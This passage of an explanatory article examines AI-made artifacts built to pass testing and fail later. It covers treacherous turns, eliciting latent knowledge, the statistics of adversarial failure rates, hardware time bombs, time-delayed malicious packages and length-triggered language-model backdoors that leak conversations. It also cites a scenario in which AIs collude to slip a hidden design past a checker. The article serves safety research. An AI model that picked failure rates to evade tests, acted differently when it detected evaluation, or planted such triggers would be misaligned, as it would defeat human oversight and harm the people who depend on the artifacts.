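# AI-generated artifacts built to pass trials and fail afterwards

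## What it means for a design to pass its trials and fail afterwards

People rely on programs, chips and other AI-generated designs that nobody can fully understand, so they test them. If a design behaves well for long enough, under enough conditions, they put it to use. People come to trust most machinery this way, and it usually works. Testing may be much less reliable if the AI system was trying to make the design fail later, because the system then had a reason to make it behave perfectly in the tests.

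Suppose a water company asks an AI system for a program to run the pumps and valves at one of its stations. The system writes forty thousand lines of code. The new program uses less electricity than the old one, but no engineer at the company can follow all of it. So the engineers put it on a test rig for a month and feed it recorded pressure readings and simulated leaks, power cuts and a jammed valve. The program handles all of these, and the company installs it. Eleven weeks later, two pressure gauges happen to show a particular pair of values at once. The program shuts the outlet valves while the pumps run at full power, and the water main bursts.

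The AI system in this story is the *generator*. The program is the *artifact*, a term for anything a generator delivers, such as source code, a chip design, a dataset, a trained model or the drawings for a bridge. The month on the rig is a *trial*, meaning any test of the artifact's behaviour used to decide whether to use it. Putting the program into real use based on that trial is *acceptance*. The pair of gauge readings is the *trigger*, and the resulting closure of valves against running pumps is the *payload*.

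Those last two words suggest that somebody meant it to happen. Whether they fit depends on how the valve-closing code got there, and the company can't learn that from the burst main.

### Why an accepted artifact may fail

The failure may have been an accident. Suppose the program counts the milliseconds since start-up in a 32-bit number. After 49.7 days the count reaches its limit and returns to zero, and any code that uses it to measure time can then go wrong. A thirty-day trial would end too early to reveal the fault. This is an *accidental fault*, a kind of mistake that human programmers make too.

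The failure may instead be a side effect of optimizing for the trial score. A process that keeps whatever does best in a test will keep things that do well for reasons that hold only in the test. In an old experiment in evolving electronic circuits, the researchers Bird and Layzell set up software to select for circuits that put out an oscillating signal, expecting it to build an oscillator. According to How We Get To Next's *Animals vs Robots*, the software built a radio. The tracks on the circuit board served as an antenna, picking up a very faint signal from the machines nearby, and the transistors amplified it. The circuit met the scoring criterion, but in a room without other machines it would presumably have had nothing to amplify.

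*Treacherous turns in the wild* (Muehlhauser 2021) describes how the computer scientist Charles Ofria tried to stop digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and mutate, from evolving to replicate faster. After every mutation, his system paused, measured the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Replication rates held steady for a while and then began to climb. Ofria had been giving the test environment the same inputs every time, and the organisms had evolved to recognise those inputs and stop replicating when they met them. As a result, they looked dead in the test and sped up again outside it.

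He then drew the test inputs from the same random mix that the organisms met in their normal environment. (An artifact's *service distribution* is the mix of inputs and conditions that it meets in real use.) This helped, but the rates still rose. The organisms now performed the tasks that sped up their replication only some of the time. One that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and could then replicate faster outside it. He finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates down each line of descent and immediately removing any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

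The organisms evolved the ability to recognize the test without planning to, because selection kept any trait that helped them pass.

Volkswagen's engineers programmed engines to detect an emissions test and behave differently during it. According to Schneier on Security's *When AIs Start Hacking* (2021), the cheat went unnoticed for years, until 2015. From the outside, this looks much like what the organisms did, but here people chose it, knowing what the test was for. That makes it a *planted failure*, which is harmful behaviour that the designer put in on purpose.

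How a failure originated affects where it is likely to be. An accidental fault can be wherever its maker made a mistake, and the maker would be glad if a test found it. A designer who plants a failure puts it where they expect nobody to look, so passing a trial is weaker evidence that the failure is absent. Side effects fall between these two cases. Selection by trial tends to leave them where the trial doesn't check, as Ofria found, but nobody chooses what they do there, whereas the designer of a planted failure can make it as harmful as they are able to.

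What "on purpose" means for an AI system is debatable. A workable reading is that the generator produced this design partly because of the harm it would cause, when it could have produced a harmless one that would have passed just as well. This reading doesn't require settling whether the generator has feelings or intentions in the full human sense. It does leave borderline cases, such as the vault with a diamond in it discussed below, but the question from here on is about planted failures.

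Such an artifact can pass a trial in three ways. Its failure can be a *time bomb*, which elapsed time or a certain amount of use sets off after the testing ends. The failure can also depend on a condition that the trial never presents. If that condition is a particular input or sequence of inputs, as with the two gauge readings at the pumping station, it is called a *cheat code*. Finally, the harm can lie in a *blind spot*, something the evaluator doesn't measure or takes on trust, so the artifact can do damage openly throughout the trial and still pass.

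### What the testers can see

The month on the rig was *black-box testing*: the engineers judged the program only by what went in and what came out. In *white-box testing* they would also have full access to the artifact's inner description, which is the source code of a program, the layout of a chip, or the numerical weights of a trained model.

The water company had the source code, but its engineers couldn't follow all of it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of advanced AI, illustrates this gap between access and understanding in *agi ruin*, a 2022 list of arguments from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Someone in the thirteenth century who was shown complete and correct drawings of an air conditioner still wouldn't see why the air comes out cold, because the design uses physical laws they have never heard of. White-box access to an artifact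 from a much more capable generator could be like that. It probably wouldn't be for a pump controller, because the physics of pumps is old and the engineers struggle mainly with the amount of code.

Testers are much better off with a *trusted reference*, a copy or specification that they know to be sound and can compare with the suspect artifact. If the new program only had to do exactly what the old one did, the company could run both on the same readings and investigate every disagreement. This would cover only the readings it tried, but any disagreement would be a fault. However, the company bought the new program because it wanted different behaviour, so a disagreement might be a warning or might be the saving in electricity that it paid for. When a generator has designed something that nobody had managed to build before, there may be no reference at all.

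### Where the worry comes from

The early writing on such designs was mostly about whether a very capable AI could be made safe by never letting it act. Such a system, called an oracle, would sit in a sealed computer and answer questions. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a paper from the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, mostly goes through ways of controlling an oracle, from sealing it in a box to shaping what it wants, and assesses how well each would work. In about half a sentence, it also notes that an oracle can offer people "brilliant technology with undetectable 'poison pills'", which are planted failures in AI-made artifacts.

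The same paper proposes a remedy in which people ask the oracle only questions that they could answer themselves, given enough time. They then pick perhaps a thousand of its answers at random and check them exhaustively. They must choose the sample after the oracle answers, since an oracle that can work out which question is a test may answer that one differently. The scheme is sensible, and a good deal of later work resembles it. Its weakness is the restriction to questions people could answer themselves, because the designs they most want from such a system are the ones they could not have produced or checked on their own.

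A longer companion paper, *Thinking inside the box*, by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, cautiously concluded that even an AI confined to answering questions presents considerable challenges. The essay *Tools versus agents* considered a related hope, that an AI could act as a tool and merely list options for people to choose from. A catastrophic plan on that list would read as an unlabelled series of dull steps (fund this laboratory, run that algorithm, send an email to some politician), and anyone judging it would depend on the tool's own summary of their combined effect.

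*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, made testing itself the central issue. Bostrom imagines researchers who carefully test a new AI in a sandbox, a closed environment where it can do no harm. The AI behaves well, and even better as it gets smarter, so they let it out. Then it turns on them. Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn. A friendly AI and an unfriendly one that wants to be let out both benefit from behaving well in the sandbox, so good behaviour there doesn't tell the researchers which kind they have.

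He adds a variation closer to the pumping station. An AI might deliberately malfunction in an interesting or reassuring way and let its makers shut it down. The engineers would think they had learned something from the post-mortem, and would trust the next system they built more than they should. The damage would then come through a later design.

Still, Bostrom's AI is itself in the sandbox, and it can notice this and decide how to act. It is an *adaptive agent*, a system that takes in new information after delivery and can change its behaviour in response to being tested. The pump program is a *fixed artifact*. Nobody changes it after delivery, and although it may keep some internal state, such as a counter, whatever it does during the trial follows from what the generator wrote beforehand. To make the program pass, the generator therefore has to guess the trials in advance. However, the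 engineers may never test the generator itself.

In his list for MIRI, Yudkowsky argues that an AI's outputs pass through a vast and partly unknown world before they have their real effects, and that people cannot tell by inspecting an output whether those effects will be good. He imagines one AI designing a nanosystem (machinery at the scale of molecules) while another AI checks the design. The designer hides in it the code for a new superintelligence that will divide the universe between the two AIs. The checker is clever enough to find the code and see what it offers, so it has good reason to approve the design, and the humans see a design that has passed its check.

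No experiment supports any of this, and it would be too strong as a claim about artifacts in general. Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. Factoring a very large number can be infeasible, for example, but checking proposed factors only takes multiplication. Yudkowsky was talking about designs powerful enough to decide the fate of the world, which he thinks are never easy to check. For ordinary artifacts, how far a passed trial can be trusted depends on whether they are easy to check, like the factors, or hard to check, like the air conditioner.

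### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, which works on the theory of AI safety, gives the most carefully worked example. An AI system controls a vault full of sensors and actuators to keep a diamond from being stolen. Its central part is a predictor that takes what the camera shows now and a sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. People can't understand most of the action sequences, but they can watch the predicted footage and say whether it looks good. A second model learns to imitate their verdicts, and the system then searches for a sequence whose predicted footage this model scores highly.

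Some action sequences keep the diamond safe, while others swap it for a fake or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond. They all produce the same footage and get the same score, so the search does not favor the sequences that keep the diamond safe.

Christiano and colleagues think it is sensible to add cameras that watch each other, but they don't want to rely on this. A sufficiently sophisticated plan might get around all the sensors, and no one can be sure beforehand whether it would. They also think that if people have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from its own security system, something has already gone badly wrong.

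By the definitions above, nobody has planted anything here. The search picks what scores well, and the fake diamond is a side effect. But the system in some sense knows about the tampering, because the predictor had to take it into account to predict correctly that the camera would go on showing a diamond after the theft. This knowledge is "latent", in the report's term, and the problem is how to get it out. A generator that has planted a failure presumably also has some representation of what the trigger does. If people could get honest answers out of it, they could just ask, and wouldn't need to understand the forty thousand lines.

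The obvious way to get answers is to attach a further component, a reporter, to the predictor and train it to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. Developers would train it on cases simple enough that people are sure of the right answer, and hope that it also answers truthfully on the hard ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training might produce. The *direct translator* puts what the predictor has worked out about the vault into human terms. The *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the footage, and gives that as its answer. Their answers are identical on the training cases, since people believe the truth in those cases. (If people sometimes label a case wrongly, the human simulator scores better, because it copies the mistake.) Their answers differ only where the footage fools people, which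 is where a reporter is needed.

The reporter, then, is also an artifact that passed its trials. Suppose the water company had trained one and asked it whether the program would ever shut the valves while the pumps were running. A human simulator would have said no, as the engineers themselves would have after a month of good results on the rig.

Christiano and colleagues say they had no argument that training wouldn't produce the human simulator, but they don't claim that it must. They also call the vault a simplified caricature. They were hopeful that another year of work would bring an answer much closer, or at least clarify the difficulty. A later proposal, in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, drops the questions. It would instead use cases without tampering to find out why the diamond normally appears on camera, then test whether a new case fits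 that explanation. In June 2026, Friedl (2026) and four co-authors set out to formalize the original problem with causal influence diagrams, graphs that show which facts affect which others and what an agent can observe when it acts.

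## What a passed trial shows about accidental faults and about planted ones

The water company's month of testing on the rig had some value, even though the water main later burst. If the program could only have failed by accident, the engineers could have used that month's results in a short calculation to estimate how often it might fail in service.

Suppose an artifact fails with probability q on each use, independently of the other uses. It passes one trial with probability 1 − q, and T trials in a row with probability (1 − q)^T. If q is one in a hundred, it has about a 37% chance of passing 100 trials in a row and about a 5% chance of passing 300. So if it passes 300, either q is below one in a hundred or something fairly unlikely has happened.

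The general rule comes from finding the failure rate q that leaves a 5% chance of a clean record after T trials. Setting (1 − q)^T = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives T × ln(1 − q) ≈ −3. For small q, ln(1 − q) is very nearly −q, so q is about 3/T. After T trials without a failure, the testers can put the failure rate below 3/T with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the Rule of Three, and Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, describe it as very accurate when T is large. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons who were reporting complication rates of zero to use it. By the rule, a surgeon with 300 operations and no disasters could still have a disaster rate of one in a hundred. The exact calculation for a 1% rate gives 299 trials, and Kaur (2026),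 in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the same number of test prompts for ruling out a 1% rate of harmful answers from an AI model.

"95% confidence" means that an artifact with a failure rate above 3/T would produce a clean record less than one time in twenty. It doesn't mean that this artifact has a 95% chance of being good enough. Calculating that chance also requires an estimate of how likely the artifact was to be bad before anyone tested it.

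The rule also assumes that the failure rate stays the same throughout the trials and in service, and that the testers notice every failure. Most importantly, it assumes that the trials resemble service, which in practice means picking them at random from the service distribution. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to convert a reliability figure from one environment to another.

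Statisticians are still extending this reasoning. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) addresses a developer who has found and dealt with some of an AI agent's failures. It gives an upper limit on the chance that the next use brings a new kind of failure. The limit holds whenever the developer decides to stop testing, unlike an ordinary limit, which can mislead a developer who keeps checking it and stops at the first good number, since that number is sometimes due to luck. The basic version assumes that test inputs are drawn independently from the distribution the agent will meet in deployment. The method can also allow for testing on a different mix of tasks, but the developer has to know how the two mixes differ.

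### How far testing gets without an adversary

Even when all the assumptions hold, some reliability requirements are too strict for a trial to confirm. In their 1993 NASA paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must be at most one in a billion. Its average time to failure is then about ten billion hours. Engineers should expect to wait 1,141,550 years for one failure if they test a single copy, and 114 years if they test 10,000. Butler and Finelli add that such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

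They also looked at two ways to shorten the testing. One is to find bugs, fix them, and extrapolate from how quickly the failure rate drops. In one experimental program, the rate fell from 98% of inputs to under 0.1% as the testers removed six bugs. But for the trend to reach the required level, they would have to remove 23, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. The other way is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and let the versions vote. If three versions each fail independently on one input in a million, two of them will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. However, when the researchers Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Measuring how often a very reliable set of versions fails together would take as long as testing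 a single ultra-reliable program.

Littlewood and Strigini came to a similar conclusion using Bayesian statistics, in which a tester starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it on the evidence. If a tester with no initial opinion watches a program run for t₀ hours without failing, they should give it a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of running for another t hours without failing. The odds are even when t equals t₀, so after a thousand hours without failure, the tester should give even odds on the next thousand. To give even odds on a billion hours, they would need to see a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years.

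Civil aviation rules did require fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. At that limit, a fleet of a thousand aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over thirty years. Littlewood and Strigini also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

Computers have become much faster since then. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a short look back at their own paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that engineers can now simulate far more hours of operation. They think the basic message still holds, because with that much testing the main doubt becomes whether to trust the simulator and the check that decides which outputs are right. They also object to readers who credited them with a fixed numerical limit on what testing can establish, since the limit depends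 on the system and the testing budget. That seems right. If the water company can tolerate one bad decision in ten thousand, 30,000 well-chosen trials would be enough, and a rig could run that many.

### When the designer chooses the failure rate

This arithmetic does not depend on why an artifact fails. If the testers draw their trials at random from the service distribution, and the artifact always treats a given input the same way, the Rule of Three covers planted failures as well as accidental ones. Chakraborty, Dziembowski and colleagues prove a version of this in *Trojan-Resilience without Cryptography* for chips that an untrusted factory may have altered. An altered chip will probably fail a test of T random inputs if it keeps no memory between inputs and gives wrong outputs on much more than 1/T of them.

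A hostile designer who plants a failure can choose q with the trials in mind, whereas a programmer who makes a mistake doesn't choose how often it will show. The designer can do this without building any randomness into the artifact, by picking a set of inputs that make up the desired share of the service distribution, such as a pair of gauge readings that comes up once in 10,000 times, and making the program fail on those.

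Suppose the water company runs 10,000 trials drawn from the service distribution and will then use the program a million times, counting each decision it makes as one use. The average number of failures that the designer gets past the testers is (1 − q)^10,000 × q × 1,000,000. Raising q adds failures in service but makes it less likely that the program ever gets there. Some values:

| Failure rate q | Chance of passing 10,000 trials | Failures in a million uses, if accepted | Average failures per program submitted |
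|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% | 1 | 1 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 10 | 9 |
| 1 in 20,000 | 61% | 50 | 30 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | 100 | 37 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 14% | 200 | 27 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.005% | 1,000 | 0.05 |

The best failure rate for the designer is almost exactly one in 10,000, or one over the number of trials. The expected number of later failures grows in proportion to the number of uses, but the best rate stays the same. About 37% of programs with this rate pass, and those that pass go on to fail about 100 times.

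A hundred failures is well within what the testers had already accepted. After 10,000 clean trials, the Rule of Three only puts the failure rate below three in 10,000, which allows up to 300 failures in a million uses. But the rule doesn't measure how severe the failures are. Many accidental faults in a pump program would be minor, such as a wrong figure on a screen, whereas the designer of a planted fault can make every failure burst a water main.

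*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) does the same calculation for an AI coding assistant that may slip security holes into the code it writes. With 1,000 tests and 10,000 uses, the assistant does best by inserting a hole about once in every 1,000 tasks. This again gives it a 37% chance of passing all the tests, and if it passes, it inserts about ten holes on average during use. In this example the assistant is the thing being tested and chooses what to do on each task, but the calculation is the same for an artifact whose designer fixed the rate beforehand.

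Their formula also covers an AI that gains something from harmless uses. If it values a harmless use at more than about a thousandth of a harmful one, its best failure rate in this example is zero, because any failure risks losing all the harmless uses. So besides catching designers, realistic trials can deter some of them, though not one that wants only the harm.

If such a designer needs only one burst main rather than a hundred failures, it can set q at one in a million. The program then passes the 10,000 trials about 99% of the time and has about a 63% chance of failing at least once in a million uses. A rate of 4.6 in a million suits the designer better, because the program still passes about 95% of the time and then has about a 99% chance of failing at least once.

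More trials would help, but the company would need an awful lot of them. Even if it ran a million trials, as many as the uses it plans, the designer could choose a rate that gives the program an even chance of passing and then an even chance of failing at least once in service. That is one success in four attempts. (Among the programs that pass, half go on to fail, the same even odds that Littlewood and Strigini worked out for honest software.)

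### When the artifact can tell a trial from service

In these examples, the designer had to limit how often the program failed only because it couldn't distinguish the trials from real use. A program that can distinguish them can behave perfectly in every trial and fail as often as the designer likes afterwards, so the testers can't put a limit on its failure rate in service.

Chakraborty and colleagues describe a "time bomb", a chip that counts its inputs, answers the first T correctly, and answers almost all later ones wrongly. It stores the first T inputs so that it can still answer correctly if one of them is repeated and somebody compares the answers. The chip therefore passes every test of up to T inputs. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that no such test gives a useful guarantee for a single chip, though they recover a limit of around 1/T by having several copies check one another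 in service. The limit from Li and colleagues would also fail here, because it too depends on behaviour in testing being a sample of behaviour in use.

A hostile AI that can tell tests from deployment only some of the time may still be able to pass every test and fail afterwards. Kovařík and colleagues analyse a model in which an input sometimes contains a giveaway, meaning something that could occur only in a test or only in deployment, and otherwise reveals nothing. If giveaways are common in deployment, the AI can behave well until it sees an input that could only come from deployment, and running more tests doesn't make it more likely to be caught. But if giveaways are mostly in tests and rare in deployment, the AI has to misbehave on inputs without giveaways or hardly ever misbehave. Each test without a giveaway is then a chance to catch it, so more tests can help.

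The engineers in the pump program should therefore care less about how many trials they run than about whether service includes any condition the rig can't produce. Keeping the trials secret makes it harder for the designer to guess their number and content, but the designer can still plant a fault triggered by a condition that arises only in service.

### What a pass does to suspicion

So far we have assumed that an artifact is hostile and calculated whether it would pass. The engineers at the water company instead have a program that passed, and they want to know whether it is hostile.

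Suppose AI systems deliver 10,000 programs, of which 100 are hostile and 9,900 are honest. Before any trial, the chance that a given program is hostile is 1%. The hostile programs all pass because they were designed to pass, but only 90% of the honest ones do, because some have accidental faults. That leaves 8,910 honest programs and 100 hostile ones, so passing the trial slightly raises the chance that a program is hostile, from 1% to about 1.1%.

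The company is right to run the trial because it removed 990 programs with accidental faults. But it removed none of the hostile programs, which now make up a larger share of those that remain.

Now suppose the testers improve the trial so that it catches half of the hostile programs and still rejects a tenth of the honest ones. Fifty hostile programs pass along with the 8,910 honest ones, and the chance that a passing program is hostile drops to about 0.6%. If the trial rejected hostile and honest programs at the same rate, a tenth of each, the chance would stay at exactly 1%. To lower it to 0.1%, the trial would have to catch about 91% of the hostile programs.

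Kaur makes the same comparison for tests that try to provoke harmful behaviour from AI models. If a test provokes such behaviour from 90% of dangerous models and 90% of safe ones, a clean result is uninformative. If the figure for safe models is only 10%, a single clean result cuts the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of nine.

The conclusion drawn from a passed trial can depend almost entirely on what the testers assume about the adversary. Kovařík and colleagues begin with what they call a naïve safety case. It assumes that a coding assistant is as likely to be misaligned as not, that a misaligned one slips up on 1% of tasks, and that an aligned one never does. After 1,000 clean tests, the probability that the assistant is misaligned is below one in 20,000. But if a misaligned assistant picks the failure rate that suits it best, about one in 1,000, it passes all the tests 37%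 of the time, and passing only lowers the probability of misalignment from 50% to about 27%. If it can recognize the tests, the probability stays at 50%. The test results don't support the 1% figure, which assumes an adversary that doesn't adjust to being tested.

A passed trial is evidence against a planted failure only to the extent that a hostile artifact would have been likelier than an honest one to fail it. With accidental faults, testers seldom need to worry about this comparison, because a faulty program is nearly always likelier than a sound one to fail a realistic trial. But a hostile designer tries to make its artifact less likely than an honest one to fail, and it may well succeed if it also removes the accidental mistakes that could get the artifact rejected early.

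## Failures set off by time, use or wear

The simplest difference between a trial and service is that service lasts longer. A designer who can delay a failure until after the trial only has to guess roughly how long testing will last, not what the testers will try. The failure can depend on a clock, a count, something that builds up as people use the artifact, or wear.

### Waiting for a date

A program that fails on a certain date has to read the date, which most computers supply, but it doesn't have to remember anything. Lipton (2015), in *Cryptography And Quicksand*, imagines a random-number generator for encryption that uses a strong method until 1 January 2016 and an easily broken one from then on. Anyone who tested its output in 2015, on a computer with the right date, would have found good random numbers.

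*9 Malicious NuGet Packages Deliver Time-Delayed Destructive Payloads* (Pandya, 2025) describes a real case that came to light in November 2025. In 2023 and 2024, someone using the name shanhai666 published nine packages of ready-made code on NuGet, a public library for programmers who use Microsoft's .NET platform. The packages had been downloaded 9,488 times. They worked as advertised, but each had about twenty harmful lines among thousands of working ones. Most of the packages handle databases, and their harmful lines compare the current date with 8 August 2027 or 29 November 2028. After that date, every database query has a one in five chance of shutting down the whole application. Pandya estimates that an online shop making 100 queries a minute would crash within about three seconds.

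Researchers at Pandya's company, Socket, found all this in the code while those dates were still years away. They reported the packages to NuGet, which has since removed them, according to SC Media's *Time-delayed malware spread by nefarious NuGet packages*. The removal doesn't affect copies that developers have already built into their own programs.

The ninth package, Sharp7Extend, communicates with industrial controllers. Its commands to the controller work for a random 30 to 90 minutes after the program starts, and then 80% of them silently fail, so a valve might not move even though the software reports success. This delay alone would get the package through a short acceptance test. However, from installation onward, each operation also has a one in five chance of crashing the program, so a test of ten operations would reveal a crash about 89% of the time. Pandya thinks users might blame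 the network or the hardware.

Testers can look for such triggers by setting the computer's clock forward. This would have worked on the database packages, which have about a 0.1% chance of surviving thirty queries with the clock set to 2029. If the failure might last only a day, testers could do one short run for each day of the next twenty years, or about 7,300 runs.

Moving the clock works less well if the program can get the date another way, such as from a time server or the dates on incoming messages. If the clock on the water company's rig is set to January 2029 but the recorded pressure readings show the heavy demand of a hot June, the pump program could be written to work properly until the two match. The engineers would have to make all the program's inputs fit the false date.

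Lipton suggests running encryption code in a sandbox where it can't keep any state. The sandbox would also have to block access to the clock, since a program can check the date without storing anything. An encryption function doesn't need a clock, but a pump program needs one to track how quickly the pressure is rising.

### The Siberian pipeline

In a well-known Cold War story that may not be true, control software passed its checks and later blew up a pipeline. The story became public in 2004, when The Moscow Times' *CIA Sabotage 'Helped Crush Soviet Economy'* and then a memoir by Thomas Reed described a CIA plan to let the Soviet Union acquire faulty technology. Reed was a former US Air Force secretary who had served on Ronald Reagan's National Security Council.

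Reed wrote that a KGB colonel had leaked a list of the Western technology Soviet agents wanted, and that when the KGB tried to steal pipeline software from a Canadian supplier, American intelligence altered it first. The software, meant to run pumps, turbines and valves, was "programmed to go haywire, after a decent interval", according to Reed, and to raise the pressure beyond what the joints and welds could stand. He described the result as the largest non-nuclear explosion ever seen from space. *Agent Farewell and the Siberian Pipeline Explosion* (2013), a post on the National Security Archive's blog, Unredacted, repeats the story but acknowledges that the archive had found no primary documents about the explosion and relied largely on Reed's recollections.

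Vasily Pchelintsev, who in 1982 headed the KGB office in the region where the blast was likely to have happened, called the story rubbish in The Moscow Times' *KGB Veteran Denies CIA Caused '82 Blast*. He knew of only one gas explosion there that year, in April. The newspaper says the book puts the blast in summer, and Unredacted puts it around Halloween. The April explosion also wasn't on the pipeline that exported gas to Western Europe. A government commission blamed the builders, who hadn't put in a bend to let the pipe expand or weights to hold it down in the marsh. Pchelintsev said nobody was hurt and workers rebuilt the damaged sections in a day.

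Pchelintsev had reasons to deny that the CIA had fooled the KGB. But he gave a place, a month and a mechanism, while nobody has produced the altered software or any record of it. The story of the altered software is therefore poor evidence that such sabotage has ever worked. If the software did cause the blast, investigators who examined only the broken pipe could easily have blamed the builders.

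### Counting operations

An artifact that has no access to the date can count its own operations instead, if its memory persists between them. Chakraborty and colleagues described a time-bomb chip that works this way.

Testers can run the artifact for longer, but each extra bit of memory doubles how far it can count. A chip that counts a billion clock ticks a second fills a 40-bit counter in about 18 minutes, a 50-bit counter in 13 days and a 56-bit counter in more than two years. Going from 40 bits to 56 is a tiny addition to a modern chip. Engineers also test a chip design in simulation before manufacture, and a typical simulation covers some millions of ticks, or a few thousandths of a second of operation at that speed.

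Trippel, Shin and colleagues, in *Bomberman* (2021), found a way to look for the counter without waiting for it to finish. They define a time bomb by the values that its trigger stores before it goes off. These values have two properties:

- No value ever repeats unless the chip is reset.
- The trigger never goes through all its possible values without going off.

If a stored value could repeat, the trigger would depend on what the chip was doing rather than on how long it had been running, so it would be a cheat code. If the stored value had gone through every possible value without causing harm, there would be no planted failure.

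The definition covers six variants. Four keep the count in a single register, a small unit of memory on the chip. They differ in whether the count rises by a fixed or varying amount, and whether it rises at regular ticks or at irregular events, such as a signal from another device. The other two spread the count over several registers, using either copies of one kind of counter or a mixture of kinds. This hides the count from anyone who watches one register at a time, because the values in a single register can repeat even though the combined values never do.

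The Bomberman software first treats every register, and every group of connected registers, as suspicious. It then tracks their values during the ordinary test simulation and clears any that repeats a value or takes every possible value. Trippel and colleagues implanted all six variants in four real designs: an encryption unit, a serial communications module and two processors. The software found every variant and wrongly flagged fewer than 1.2% of the candidates, in simulations of less than a million clock ticks.

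Large registers were difficult at first because a 128-bit register can't go through all its values and may not repeat one. The solution was to run the same tests twice without resetting the chip. Most legitimate registers hold values that depend on the inputs, so they take the same values again, while a time bomb's counter keeps changing. On the encryption unit, repeating the same 75 encryptions ruled out every legitimate register as a time bomb.

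In one of the processors, Bomberman flagged 19 items, six of which were the implanted time bombs. Three of the others were legitimate counters for timeouts and performance, and the rest never changed value during the tests. Engineers still have to decide which counters belong in the design, and this could be the hardest part of the job with an AI-made chip that nobody fully understands. A hostile designer could presumably also use a legitimate counter, such as a record of hours in service, as the clock for a planted failure.

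Trippel and colleagues acknowledge that their software would miss a counter that stores its count in an analogue quantity rather than in a register, and one that resets itself when it detects certain behaviour in the circuit. They also assume that the tests would catch the harm if the trigger fired. A small counter could therefore run through all its values, cause harm that nobody measured, and be judged safe. The method requires white-box access to the design. On a chip already in service, regularly cutting the power can reset the simplest counters to zero.

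### When conversations grow

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, normally has no counter. Its weights stay the same from one conversation to the next. But every time the user writes something, the model receives the whole conversation so far, which keeps getting longer.

Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026), in *MetaBackdoor*, used this length as a trigger. They added examples to a model's training data that taught it to misbehave on long inputs. No special word sets off the failure, so the user can cause it just by continuing to talk. In their "time bomb" experiment, the harmful behaviour was an attempt to email the conversation to an outsider. They measured length in tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model reads:

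| Length of conversation | Trials | Correct leak of the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Under 500 tokens | 100 | 1% |
| 500 to 700 tokens | 46 | 37% |
| 700 tokens or more | 32 | 75% |

Seven hundred tokens is only about 500 English words, so a tester who tried the model on short questions could easily miss a failure that users would meet on their first day. Wen and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept. They counted a leak as correct if its first 30 tokens matched the conversation. Whether the email would be sent depends on the software around the model.

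The researchers also checked that the model was responding to length. Models track word order by giving each token a position number. In a simpler experiment with a threshold of 90 tokens, inputs of 30 to 60 tokens did not set off the failure, but the same inputs set it off every time when the researchers spaced the position numbers three apart. Padding that the model was set to ignore had no effect. The model had learned to respond to the distance between tokens, as measured by their position numbers.

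Defences that search for suspicious words had few to find. One of them deletes words that look out of place, and at its most aggressive setting the attack still succeeded 90.5% of the time. Any reduction came from making the inputs shorter. Another defence mixes extra text into the input and checks how the answers change. It detected the planted failure only when the extra text made the input longer than the threshold.

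Wen and colleagues don't claim that such triggers are undetectable. Testers who know about them can vary the length of a request while keeping its meaning the same, and look for a sudden change in behaviour. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* suggests comparing behaviour at 500 and 5,000 tokens. The trigger is also easier to find because the behaviour starts to appear just below the threshold. In one experiment, a model that revealed its private instructions above 64 tokens already did so 15% of the time at 60. But testers may not try inputs long enough to reach the threshold, and Wen and colleagues also built a trigger that varying the length alone wouldn't reveal, because it requires both a long input and a particular marker at its start.

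This kind of time bomb can't count across conversations, because each new conversation starts from zero. *Delayed Backdoor Attacks* (2026) describes a prototype that can, but it needs an added component that stores how often the trigger has appeared. Until the count is high enough, the prototype suppresses the harmful behaviour even when the trigger is present. Testers of a deployed model therefore need to know what it can store outside its weights, including any notes or files it writes in one conversation and reads in another.

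### Wearing out

Some artifacts can fail because their materials change with age, without needing a clock or a memory. Shiyanovskii, Wolff and colleagues (2009), in *Exploiting Semiconductor Properties for Hardware Trojans*, proposed that an engineer at a chip factory could slightly alter the manufacturing process so that chips meant to last ten years or more would wear out in a few months or years. The chips would perform normally when new. The paper discusses several kinds of wear, including insulating layers breaking down and electric current gradually moving the metal atoms in a wire until the wire breaks. The paper is conceptual, and the researchers left even simulations for later work.

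Small alterations would be enough because the lifetime depends exponentially on some properties of the material. For wear caused by current, the paper gives the median time to failure as

lifetime = A × j^(−n) × exp(E/kT)

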